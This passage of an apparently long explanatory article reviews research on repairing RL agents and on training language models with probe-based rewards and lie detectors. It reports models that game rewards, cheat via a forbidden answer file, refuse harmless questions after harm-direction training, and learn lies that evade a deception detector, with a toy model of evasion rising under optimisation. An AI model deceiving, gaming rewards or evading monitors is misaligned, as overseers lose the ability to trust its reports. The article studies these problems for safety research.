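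Blurring or cropping the images without regard to the boxes didn't help, and in some tasks it made the agent worse. So the gain doesn't come merely from training on altered images. But blurring the whole image also obscures the objects the agent needs. A stricter control would put the boxes in the wrong places, but Guan and colleagues didn't run one.

Guan and colleagues also tried training the agent's own saliency map to match the human boxes, but this agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks. They suspect that matching the boxes conflicted with seeking reward. Another implementation might do better, but the result favours training the agent on how it responds when irrelevant things change over training it on its saliency map.

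EXPAND depends on the trainer knowing which objects are irrelevant. In Pong, the program marked the ball and both paddles, so the opponent's paddle stayed sharp in every blurred copy. The extra losses therefore did not discourage the agent from following it. Most people would probably have marked the same three objects. The SCoBots' decision tree was useful because it revealed a mistake nobody was looking for.

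### Patches, edits and rules

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) lets people correct an agent by editing its explanation. The program describes each decision of a Super Mario agent in a template sentence, which gives two features of the situation, the chosen action, how safe the action is, and the goal it serves. A user can also ask why the agent didn't do something else. To correct the agent, the user changes the entries in the sentence, for instance replacing running right to make progress with jumping right to kill an enemy. The agent then practises for 5 to 30 seconds in a small environment that fits the description. It begins with the suggested action and receives reward only for the suggested goal. The new behaviour replaces the old one in every state that has the chosen features.

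Thirteen people with no expertise in reinforcement learning used the program on a level where the agent failed at three points. Twelve got the agent through the level, and fixing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average. Only eight people could make all the changes they wanted. For comparison, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi trained eight new agents with modified rewards, each taking 3 to 7 hours. Six of these agents overcame two of the faults, and the other two agents overcame none.

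This is good evidence that local patches are quick, but it doesn't show that the explanations were necessary, because all thirteen people had them. Someone who sees Mario run into an enemy might well suggest a jump without reading why he ran.

Researchers edited by hand the network of an agent trained to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. They used attribution to find which parts of a hidden layer responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws, then changed the weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, the agent's failures due to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while its other failures hardly changed. The edit deliberately made the agent worse, but it confirmed that attribution had found something the agent used.

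The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edit had about 39% of that effect, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Using this kind of edit to stop an agent relying on a wrong cue could easily leave most of that reliance in place.

The same researchers found that agents trained on more levels were easier to interpret. On average, the researchers judged 20% of the features meaningful in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The agents trained on 100 levels also completed fewer than two-thirds of new levels, while those trained on 100,000 completed over 99%. The researchers consider the link between diverse training and interpretable features highly unproven, but if it holds, the agents that most need correction are also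 the hardest to explain.

LEGIBLE, a method by Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, leaves the network alone and corrects the agent's actions while it plays. It works as follows:

1. A program records 600 episodes and looks for simple rules that describe the agent's choices. One such rule is that Pac-Man avoids going north when there is a wall to the north.
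2. A person supplies symmetries of the game, and the program uses them to extend each rule, in this case to the other three directions.
3. The agent plays again while the program enforces the extended rules, blocking or prescribing actions.
4. If the reward rises significantly, the agent had a weakness there. The program then combines the helpful rules, keeping those that raise the total reward further.

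People supply the knowledge about symmetry, but the environment reward determines which rules stay. Tappler and colleagues compared the corrected agents with agents trained for twice as long. They also tested randomly generated rules, which had the same lengths as the mined rules and used the same feature values. The last two columns give the share of rule sets that revealed a weakness:

| Environment | Reward before | Double training | With LEGIBLE | Extended rules | Random rules |
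| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pac-Man, small | 1,024 | 1,018 | 1,269 | 13% | 1% |
| Pac-Man, original size | 1,591 | 1,552 | 2,014 | 16% | 0% |
| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 | 5% | 14% |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 | 12% | 20% |
| Merging | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 | 16% | 24% |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 12% | 0% |
| Roundabout | 361 | 499 | 777 | 11% | 6% |

LEGIBLE did better than double training in all eleven environments, though only slightly at the intersection. Extra training barely helped in Pac-Man, so the rules corrected a problem that the agent wasn't going to fix by itself.

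The random rules make the driving results harder to interpret. In three of the five driving environments, they revealed weaknesses more often than the extended rules did. One of these was the fast highway, where LEGIBLE quadrupled the reward. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their symmetries may not suit these environments, or that the agents had other kinds of weakness. They didn't report how much reward an agent would gain from the best random rules. On the highway, that gain could match LEGIBLE's, which would mean the improvement came from trying many rules and keeping the ones that worked. In Pac-Man, random rules rarely helped, so the content of the extended rules clearly mattered.

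### Whether explanations help with repairs

None of these studies compared agents repaired by people who had seen an explanation of the broken agent with agents repaired by people who hadn't, so they don't show whether explanations help people repair agents. There is better evidence that explanations help people notice faults. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Olson and colleagues with a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see the position of its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw counterfactual states, which are altered game scenes in which the agent would have acted differently.

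Rachum and colleagues also cite three audits, all on language models, with less encouraging results. ALMANACS (2023), by Mills and colleagues, used a language model as an automated predictor and found that it did no better with any explanation method than with no explanation. Pando (2026), by Zhong and colleagues, found that most methods with access to a model's internals did no better than prompting the model from outside on the same budget. AuditBench (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that tools that scored well in isolation often failed to help an AI agent investigate a model.

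The AuditBench result seems the most relevant to repairs, because it suggests that an accurate explanation can be of little use to whoever receives it. But all three audits tested prediction or detection. A repairer also has to turn the diagnosis into a change that works, which was the difficult part in Skiing.

Rachum and colleagues propose to measure repairs directly with a benchmark called EvalXRL. They would deliberately break an agent and give a coding model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, the agent, its source code and one explanation method. The model could run experiments, use the method repeatedly, retrain the agent and submit a repaired version. The repair score is:

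score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken)

The main score is the share of the agent's lost task performance, P, that the repair recovers, limited to between 0 and 1. If P is 2 for the broken agent, 10 for the healthy one and 8 for the repaired one, the score is 0.75. A second coding model gets no explanation method. If it scores 0.60, only the difference of 0.15 is credited to the explanation. A third model, the oracle, gets a plain description of the fault, and its score shows roughly how much a perfect diagnosis would help.

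One of the planned faults is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, in a small grid with treasures worth 1 and 10. With the correct setting, a large treasure five steps away has a discounted value of about 9.5, and a small one two steps away has a value of about 0.98. With the fault, the large treasure's value falls to about 0.02 and the small one's to 0.09, so the agent chooses the small one. Other faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a traffic-light controller trained only on quiet roads.

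EvalXRL has no results yet. The August 2026 paper describes the design and some hypotheses but leaves the pilot to a follow-up, which doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. One hypothesis is that at least one explanation method will lead to worse repairs than no explanation, because it draws attention to a symptom that is real but didn't cause the fault.

Explanations may not be able to help much in this design. A coding model can find a discount factor of 0.3 by opening the right file, so it could score very well on such faults without explanations. Rachum and colleagues argue that a method that fails to help a coder with full access is unlikely to help one with less. It seems at least as plausible that the method would help the coder with less access, since an explanation should matter most to someone who can't read the code.

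The repair score also couldn't be used to detect the Pong shortcut if it were calculated from the normal game. The corrected agent scores only 0.3 points more than the flawed one in that game, so the repair score's denominator would be close to zero. EvalXRL allows a separate test for scoring, such as Pong with an invisible opponent, but whoever writes that test must already know about the shortcut.

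Finally, EvalXRL has no random-explanation control. Each explanation method comes as a package of papers, code and analysis tools. This package might help a coding model simply by prompting it to investigate more thoroughly. Rachum and colleagues suggest comparing long and short versions of the same package. A more informative control would give the model the same package with explanations computed from a different agent.

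## Rewarding a language model from its internal features (RLFR)

People can correct a Pong agent because anyone can see it miss the ball, but a language model's mistakes are often harder to spot. A long answer to a legal question may contain sixty checkable claims, and someone has to look up each one to find the false ones. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) try to avoid most of this work by taking the reward from a language model's internal activations. They use their method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model makes up. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company whose plan to use its tools in training has drawn criticism.

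A language model trained by reinforcement learning is an agent like the drone, except that its actions are tokens (words or parts of words). Its policy gives every possible next token a probability. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) instead treats the whole output as one action in response to a prompt, which is equivalent if the reward arrives only at the end. In a typical training step, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the optimiser makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If four answers earn 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, the average is 0.3, so the first answer becomes more likely and the other three less likely.

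In mathematics, a program can often compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with the right one. Checking factual claims is slower, but the model's activations may already contain information about whether a claim is true. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on the company's website, offers some guesses about why a model would state a falsehood anyway. The model may assign some probability to the user wanting fiction rather than facts, or earlier training may have rewarded confident writing. The part of the network that checks facts may also have little influence on the output.

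### From a claim to a reward

The model in the experiment is Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. RLFR works as follows:

1. A localisation probe goes through the answer token by token and marks each checkable claim, such as a name, a date or a citation.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. Claims that score at least 0.7 go on to the next step.
3. The model sees its answer again in a new prompt, which presents it as a student's work and points out the suspect claim. The model chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation that does so.
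4. A correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error. A separate retraction probe does the same for retractions.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with higher rewards become more likely.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, provided the labels used to train the probes. It checked about 5 million claims in the original model's answers and found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, with the rest undecided. The original model then tried to correct or retract the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded about 660,000 of these attempts. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

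The probe's score is only part of the reward. A frozen copy of Gemma first judges in words whether the text is readable and specific. Unreadable text earns −0.2 and vague text earns 0. Otherwise the rewards are roughly:

correction: p(fixed)

retraction: 0.65 × [p(correctly retracted) − λ]

The factor of 0.65 reduces the reward for retractions because they are easier. The program raises λ when more than 40% of the attempts are retractions and lowers it when fewer are. It also keeps the scores between 0.1 and 0.95 before applying the factor. The rules include no reward for maintaining a claim, even a true one.

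### Why calibration matters

A probe is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies. Of 100 corrections that score 0.3, about 30 should fix the error. Calibration differs from ranking, which researchers often measure by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random false claim higher than a random true one. The classification probe has an AUC of 0.94. Halving all its scores would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin the calibration.

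A probe that ranks corrections well is enough to choose the best of several. To choose between a correction and a retraction, the model also needs the probes' scores to be calibrated. Suppose λ is 0 and the model has a 30% chance of correcting a date properly and a 90% chance of retracting it properly. With calibrated probes, correcting earns 0.3 on average and retracting earns 0.65 × 0.9, or about 0.59, so the model learns to retract the date. If the correction probe were overconfident and gave the same corrections 0.7, the model would learn to guess a new date instead.

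Prasad and colleagues found that their probes were well calibrated on held-out examples. But those examples came from the original model, and training pushes the model towards texts with high scores. A score of 0.8 on these texts may no longer mean an 80% chance of success.

### Reading a frozen copy

RLFR's main safeguard is to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model instead of the model being trained. The copy processes each finished attempt, and the probes score its activations. A given text in a given context therefore always gets the same score, even as the trained model's weights change, so the model can raise its score only by writing something different. In SGQN, by contrast, training changes the agent and its saliency map together.

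If the probes read the model being trained instead, it could keep writing the same falsehoods while its activations changed so that the probes no longer detected those falsehoods. Training causes this change most directly when gradients pass through the probe. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that blocking those gradients doesn't fully solve the problem, because the activations still change as the model's weights do.

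Even with the frozen copy, the model could learn to write text that scores well without being true. For example, if the correction probe has learned that successful corrections often begin by denying that something exists, the model could earn reward by denying the existence of real things. A KL penalty discourages large changes to the model's writing, and the readability check rules out gibberish, but a fluent falsehood can pass both. The KL penalty also limits change only loosely, since the program replaces its reference model with the current one after 192 of the 360 training steps.

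Reading a frozen copy also has a drawback. The copy's activations explain the agent at the start of training, but later they only show how the old model responds to the new model's text. If the new model wrote the same text for different reasons, it would get the same reward. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) calls this problem textual reward aliasing and tries to solve it by rewarding patterns in the model's attention as well as correct results.

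### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR reduces hallucinations by 58%. They asked the models 999 held-out questions and had Gemini count the false claims. The averages over three random seeds show where the reduction comes from:

| Version | False claims per answer | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
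| Trained model with corrections placed in its text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after counting what the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

The 10 points are a side effect of the training, since the reward applies to the attempts at repair and not to the original answers. For the 35 points, the probes must run while the model writes. When they flag a claim, the program adds the model's correction or retraction to the answer, and the model continues from there. The rest of the answer then contains fewer false claims, perhaps because the model no longer builds on the error or because the correction makes its later claims more cautious. The last 13 points come from false claims that the added text corrects or retracts.

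Anyone who used the trained model without the probes would therefore get only the 10 points. The other 48 depend on monitoring at run time. But training also makes the monitoring more useful, and one can estimate by how much from the detailed results, using a single attempt at each repair:

| | Without run-time monitoring | With run-time monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0% | 31% |
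| Trained model | 10% | 57% |

Monitoring achieves more than half of the reduction without reinforcement learning. Training adds about 25 percentage points when monitoring is running. The last point or so of the 58% reduction comes from generating 32 attempts for each flagged claim and using the probes to help choose one.

Little of this reduction in false claims comes from shorter answers. When it wrote without corrections, the trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6). With corrections it made about 59, but the share of false claims also fell, from 28% to 16%.

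The 7.4 remaining claims counted as false in the average answer include about 6.5 false claims that the model neither corrected nor retracted. The rest, almost one per answer, are true claims that the probes flagged by mistake and the model then altered or withdrew. Retractions also count as full successes, though a reader who wanted to know a date learns only that the model isn't sure of it.

### Cost and other abilities

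Using Gemini with web search as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,064, at 32,768 attempts per step and $35 per thousand searches. Running the reward pipeline cost $3,818, or about 90 times less.

This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded the 660,000 attempts. At the same price per search, the labels would have cost roughly $58,000. Including that cost, the saving on a single run would be less than sixfold. The probes become much better value if researchers reuse them, for example to test several versions of the training procedure on the same model.

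Labels can cost less than this. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses probes on a frozen model to predict whether an answer meets each criterion in a written list. The labels for the probe used in reinforcement learning came from GPT-4o and cost about $2.43. They didn't require the large fact-checking operation that RLFR needed.

Training hardly affected Gemma's scores on ten standard benchmarks. The largest change was a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In a blind comparison of about 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. The mathematics results are less reassuring, because the original model scored 23.3 on the MATH benchmark with Prasad and colleagues' test software, while Google reports 83.8. A test that underestimates the model's ability by this much could easily fail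 to detect a loss.

### Signs of reward gaming

The appendices show how the model's behaviour changed during training. In the next table, the first two percentages refer to false claims that the probes flagged, and the last one to true claims that they flagged by mistake:

| Training step | Errors fixed | Errors correctly retracted | True claims maintained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 37.1% |
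| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% | 5.4% |
| 96 | 9.9% | 20.9% | 0.3% |
| 180 | 12.4% | 31.9% | 0.7% |
| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 0.0% |

By step 60, the model had learned to earn reward easily by retracting far more often, and it fixed fewer errors than before training. The rising λ then probably made retractions less rewarding, and the model switched to corrections, many of which failed at first. So the rule about the mix of corrections and retractions, rather than the probes, seems to have stopped the model from relying on retractions.

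The last column shows that by the end of training, the model never maintained a claim that the probes had flagged, even when the claim was true. The rules didn't prevent this failure, which one would expect when the model gets no reward for maintaining claims. In one published example, an answer about contract law included a sculptor who refused to finish a statue, apparently as an illustration. The model "corrected" this by stating that no such sculptor was known.

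Prasad and colleagues publish 20 randomly chosen repairs, and Gemini graded seven of them as fixed. Most of these seven replace a specific falsehood with a general statement. In one, the model had invented a 2010 cancer study. Its correction denied that the study existed and added that "numerous studies" had explored the subject. The correction is true and usefully removes a false citation, but it contains little information and is hard to get wrong. Such corrections may be a mild form of gaming, although Gemini's grading rules accept them.

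Other repairs retract too much. After citing a paper on soft actor-critic (the algorithm behind the base agents in UTILITY) with the wrong conference and authors, the model wrote in its retraction that it didn't recognise any such algorithm. It also denied that a famous tax case existed when only the details it had given were wrong. In about 3% of answers, a bad repair near the beginning disrupted the rest of the answer. In one answer about a real Supreme Court case, the model kept discussing the case and then retracting what it had written, because it had earlier denied knowing of the case.

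None of this suggests that the probes' scores had become completely unrelated to the truth. Gemini's grades, which don't come from the probes, improved greatly during training. But the grades aren't fully independent of the probes, because Gemini also produced the probes' training labels, using much the same instructions. If Gemini consistently marks a certain kind of error as correct, the probes will learn to reward that error and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked over 500 examples by hand, but they don't report how often Gemini was wrong.

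### Do the probes still work on the trained model?

RLFR would be less useful if training made the probes unreliable as monitors. To test this, Prasad and colleagues had the trained model write 32 attempts at each repair, then used the probes to choose among them. This fixed 22.7% of errors when the probes ran on the frozen copy's activations and 22.9% when they ran on the trained model's. Training therefore hadn't shifted the activations enough to affect the choice much.

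This test can't detect text that misleads the probes in both models. Checking whether the probes can still pick out good attempts might reveal such text. Using the probes to choose from 32 attempts, instead of taking one, raised the original model's success rate from 17% to 31%, but raised the trained model's only from 52% to 55%. Training may already have taught the model most of what the probes reward. The probes may also have become worse at distinguishing good repairs from bad ones, and comparing their scores with Gemini's grades on the trained model's attempts would help to show whether they have.

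The probes that detect hallucinations worked about as well after training, catching about 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's. This is less surprising, since the reward never included their scores.

### Features, labels or rules?

Prasad and colleagues report no run with random or shuffled probe scores, and such a run might have done fairly well. The other rules would still reward any readable, specific correction or retraction, give nothing for maintaining a claim, and push the model towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions. With that mix and its old success rates, the original model would have resolved about 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 69%, or 37%, of the errors. This rough estimate accounts for more than half of the rise from 17% to 52%. The probe scores probably explain much of the rest, since the share of errors fixed rose to 16.5% and the new mix alone would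 have given only about 9%.

There is better evidence that the scores contain useful information. Prasad and colleagues had the original model write 256 attempts at each repair. When the probes picked the best attempt, 34% of the repairs succeeded, compared with 22% when Gemma rated its own attempts from 1 to 10. In both cases, a majority vote had already decided whether to correct, retract or maintain, so the difference comes from the ranking. In an earlier version of the project, training the model on Gemma's ratings made it hallucinate more.

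It is less clear that the advantage comes from Gemma's internal features. The reward probes were trained on more than 600,000 graded attempts, while Gemma rated the attempts without such training. A fairer comparison would be with a small classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text. If it did equally well, the advantage would probably come from the labels, and there would be little reason to call the reward an explanation of the model.

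Prasad and colleagues also tested the labels by fine-tuning Gemma on the data that had trained the reward probes. With monitoring and corrections in the text, hallucinations fell by 39%, compared with 31% for the original model and 57% after reinforcement learning. Without monitoring and corrections, the fine-tuned model hallucinated as much as the original. They ran this comparison only once.

### Later work with internal rewards

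Researchers had used interpretable features in rewards before RLFR. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on human preferences. Its score is a weighted sum of features, one of which responds to ethical considerations. Researchers can see which features raised a score and change their weights. RLFR's probes output only a probability, so it is harder to find out why a text scored well.

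Nobody seems to have repeated the hallucination experiment independently, but several projects in 2026 have used similar rewards. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) targets padding, the reasoning that a model keeps writing when it could already give the right answer. A probe scores each solution for padding by reading a frozen copy of the original model, and a solution that scores too high loses its reward, even if its answer is correct. A separate program checks the answer, so a low padding score can't earn a reward for a wrong one.

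On programming problems, the share of padded solutions fell from 27% to 8%. A GPT-4.1 judge without access to the probe's scores rated 73% of the solutions as free of padding, up from 49%. Penalising length instead of padding made padding more common, so shorter solutions alone don't explain the result. The effect on accuracy is uncertain. The best score during training rose from 30% to 37%, but accuracy in the final test fell from 21% to 18%. Parekh and Goyal trained each version only once and didn't test a random probe.

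*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a similar division of labour to train a model that invents practice tasks. A program first rejects invalid tasks, then a probe on a frozen model ranks the rest by their likely usefulness. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a probe on the model being trained to predict its expected reward. This prediction serves as the baseline for judging each answer, and the reward itself stays the same.

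Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, ran the random control that RLFR lacks and found that the content of the internal signal mattered in their experiment. Their model had to combine numbers to reach a target, and could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the answer. With ordinary training, the share of attempts that cheated rose from about 15% to 100%. Subtracting from the reward a score based on a random direction in the model's activations made no difference. When the score came from a direction associated with cheating, the model almost stopped cheating and solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly.

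They also compared ways of reading the activations. When gradients passed through the probe, its accuracy on the trained model fell from 98% to 57%, close to guessing. In the other versions it stayed between 87% and 90%. A new probe reached 97% to 98% in every case, so the activations still contained the information but represented it differently. The version with a frozen reader also did best on an unfamiliar chess task, solving 71% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 48% to 60% for the others. But the frozen reader was a larger model, which may explain some of its advantage.

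Cheating of this kind is easy to detect without a probe, because the model has to open a particular file. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a very small model that learned to copy a wrong answer from its prompt. A probe detected this almost perfectly, but so did a program that compared the model's answer with the one in the prompt. Internal rewards are therefore more promising for behaviour that is hard to check, such as hallucination.

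Prasad and colleagues suggest sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, as a future target. Fel and colleagues tried this with a training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Adjusting the reward for each example with a sycophancy probe worked no better than lowering the learning rate. Fewer than 1% of the examples looked sycophantic by themselves, so scoring them individually left almost nothing to penalise. Penalising the influence of the sycophancy direction on the model's preference between the two answers worked better.

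In another of their experiments, the reward consisted only of the internal score and a KL penalty. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to avoid harmful answers, using a direction, in a frozen copy of the model, that separates harmful text from safe text. The trained model's harmfulness on a standard test fell from 0.70 to 0.01. But it also answered fewer harmless questions, 67% instead of 91%, on a set that they hadn't used to choose the final version. Refusing a harmless question is a safe way to get a low harm score, and the reward had no term for answering it.

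## Training with a lie detector in the loop

A lie detector flags answers that contradict information the model has been given or otherwise appears to have, whereas probes that reward factual accuracy flag any false claim. The detector is usually a probe too, trained on examples of honest and deceptive answers. A model trained with one may become honest, or it may keep lying in ways the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025) produced both outcomes with the same data and starting model in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

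### Where the detector enters

Many language models learn from labellers, who compare two answers and pick the better one. Cundy and Gleave imagine a developer with two kinds of labeller. Cheap ones can't recognise a lie and tend to prefer it to the truth. Expensive ones recognise lies, but the developer can't afford to have them check everything. Their procedure, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), uses a detector to decide who checks what:

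1. Expensive labellers mark a small share of the answers, usually 5%, as truthful or deceptive.
2. A simple classifier learns to tell the two apart from the original model's activations in a middle layer.
3. The classifier scores all the other answers. Those it flags go to an expensive labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one.
4. The model trains on the labellers' choices.

The detector isn't used after step 3. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) stresses that the detector affects the model only through the preference data and isn't part of the reward function. But the model still has an incentive to lie, because the answer that labellers like best is a lie that the detector misses.

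The data come from DolusChat, a set of 65,000 artificial conversations that Cundy and Gleave used other language models to generate. In one, the assistant runs an app that has accidentally recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant admits the incident in the truthful answer and denies it in the deceptive one. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the information in the prompt.

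A formula stands in for the labellers. It gives an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, and then sets the chance of preferring the lie:

P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / [exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth)]

Labellers therefore prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie 12% of the time.

### Accuracy, exploration and the KL penalty

Cundy and Gleave ran most of their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which they trained in two ways. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes eight answers to each prompt and learns from how their scores compare. The scores come from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict the labellers' choices. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses recorded pairs of answers instead of having the model write new ones during training. It makes the preferred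 answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely.

The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts. The third column is calculated from the formula. For example, if the detector catches 57% of lies, labellers prefer the lie in 0.57 × 12% + 0.43 × 73% = 38% of comparisons.

| Training | Lies caught by the detector | Comparisons won by the lie | Deceptive answers afterwards |
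| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

The original model gave deceptive answers to 22% of prompts, often because the prompt told it to lie. Compared with the original, two of the three trained models were somewhat more honest, and the other was far more deceptive.

The 93% figure is strong evidence of evasion. Truthful answers won 62% of the comparisons in that model's data, so a model that had learned only that truthful answers tend to win would have become honest. This model must have learned something about which lies win. Cundy and Gleave confirm that policies trained with GRPO almost always evade the detector used to label their data.

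Lying drops abruptly once the detector catches enough lies. With GRPO, models lied in more than 85% of answers when the detector caught 60% to 70% of lies, and in less than 25% when it caught over 80%. A developer can catch more lies with the same detector by lowering the score at which it flags an answer. Raising the share of lies caught from 68% to 91% increased the share of truthful answers flagged by mistake from 0.1% to 1%, which seems worthwhile. Catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

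Cundy and Gleave suggest that an accurate detector leaves too few undetected lies in the data for the reward model to learn what distinguishes them. To test this, they trained a better-informed reward model on the exact rewards rather than the labellers' choices. With this reward model, GRPO produced honest models only when the detector caught more than about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% before. This result supports their explanation, but it also suggests that developers with better reward models will need better detectors.

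Exploration probably explains most of the difference between GRPO and DPO. A model trained with GRPO tries many answers and gets a score for each, so it can find the lies that score best. DPO uses one fixed lie per prompt, so the model can learn how often lies win overall but has little chance to learn which ones do. Models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of answers at realistic detector accuracies, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse.

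I would hesitate to conclude that DPO is safe. It usually improves a model less than GRPO does, and DolusChat has no measure of how useful an answer is, so the experiments can't show what developers would give up by using DPO. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes that in earlier research, direct methods like DPO improved a model at first and then made it worse.

The KL penalty made a large difference when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, GRPO with a weak penalty produced undetected lies in about 90% of answers. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, the strongest penalty cut deception to about 25% (the paper itself describes a fall towards zero). With a detector that caught 91% of lies, the penalty mattered much less, and with DPO it hardly mattered. The penalty helped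 only because the starting model was fairly honest.

### A toy example

A small calculation shows how the strength of the penalty and the rarity of undetected lies work together. Training with a KL penalty maximises

average reward − β × KL, where KL = Σ π log(π / π₀)

Here π₀ is the probability of each behaviour before training, π is its probability afterwards, and β is the weight of the penalty. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one behaviour to another gains nothing, so R − β log(π / π₀) has to be the same for all of them. Solving for π gives

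π ∝ π₀ exp(R / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this in full, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call the result the Boltzmann distribution.

Suppose a model has three behaviours. It is honest 30% of the time, openly deceptive 69.9% of the time, and deceptive in a way the detector misses 0.1% of the time. These earn rewards of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9. For β = 0.1, the three weights are 0.3 × e⁶ ≈ 121, 0.699 × e¹ ≈ 1.9 and 0.001 × e⁹ ≈ 8.1. The weights add up to 131, so honesty's share is 121/131, or 92%.

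| β | Honest | Openly deceptive | Undetected deceptive | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 41% | 58% | 0.2% | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 1.5% | 6% | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 43% | under 0.01% | 57% | 0.77 |

More optimisation at first replaces open deception with honesty, but later replaces honesty with undetected deception. Honesty peaks at about 93%, near β = 0.11. A developer who watched only the average reward and the number of detected lies would miss the later decline in honesty, because both measures improve all the way down the table.

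The ratio of undetected deception to honesty is (0.001 / 0.3) × exp(0.3 / β), so the two are equally common at β ≈ 0.053. If a better detector made undetected deception a hundred times rarer at the start, honesty at β = 0.05 would be 99% instead of 43%, but the two would still be equally common at β ≈ 0.029. A better detector can therefore make honesty much more common at a given strength of optimisation, but as long as undetected deception earns more than honesty, a low enough β will still make deception more common.

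The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training may never reach. A behaviour has to occur before GRPO can reinforce it. In Cundy and Gleave's runs, the model wrote 150,000 answers, so a behaviour with a starting rate of 0.1% would appear about 150 times even if it never became more common. DPO would train on it only if it appeared in the recorded data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the same rise and fall in language models, using a second reward model in place of human judgement. In that study, adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model. The penalty may therefore work mainly by stopping the model before it moves too far from its starting point, which a developer could also do by ending training early.

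### Would random checks have done as well?

A developer could skip the detector and send answers to the expensive labellers at random. Cundy and Gleave compare the two on paper, though they didn't train a model with random checks. In their main setting, half of the answers are lies. A detector that catches 80% of these and flags 1% of truthful answers would require about 54,600 expensive labels for 120,000 answers, including those used to train it. The same number of random checks would cover 45.5% of all answers. A lie would then earn 0.455 × (−1) + 0.545 × 2, or about 0.64 on average, which is less than the 1 for the truth. (The paper prints −0.29, but its formula gives 0.64.)

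Cundy and Gleave concede that the detector has no clear advantage over random checks, which may even be better. With the detector, the average lie earns −0.4, but the lies it misses still earn 2, and GRPO can search for them. With random checks, every lie is equally likely to be caught, so GRPO can't find lies that are more likely to escape.

The detector is more valuable when lies are rare. If only 10% of answers are deceptive, a detector trained on 300 lies would bring the total to about 18,000 expensive labels. Using the same number for random checks would cover 15% of answers, and lies would receive an average reward of 1.55, more than truthful answers. Data with few lies is also more realistic, so a training run comparing the two methods on such data would be worth doing.

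### Probes inside the reward or the loss

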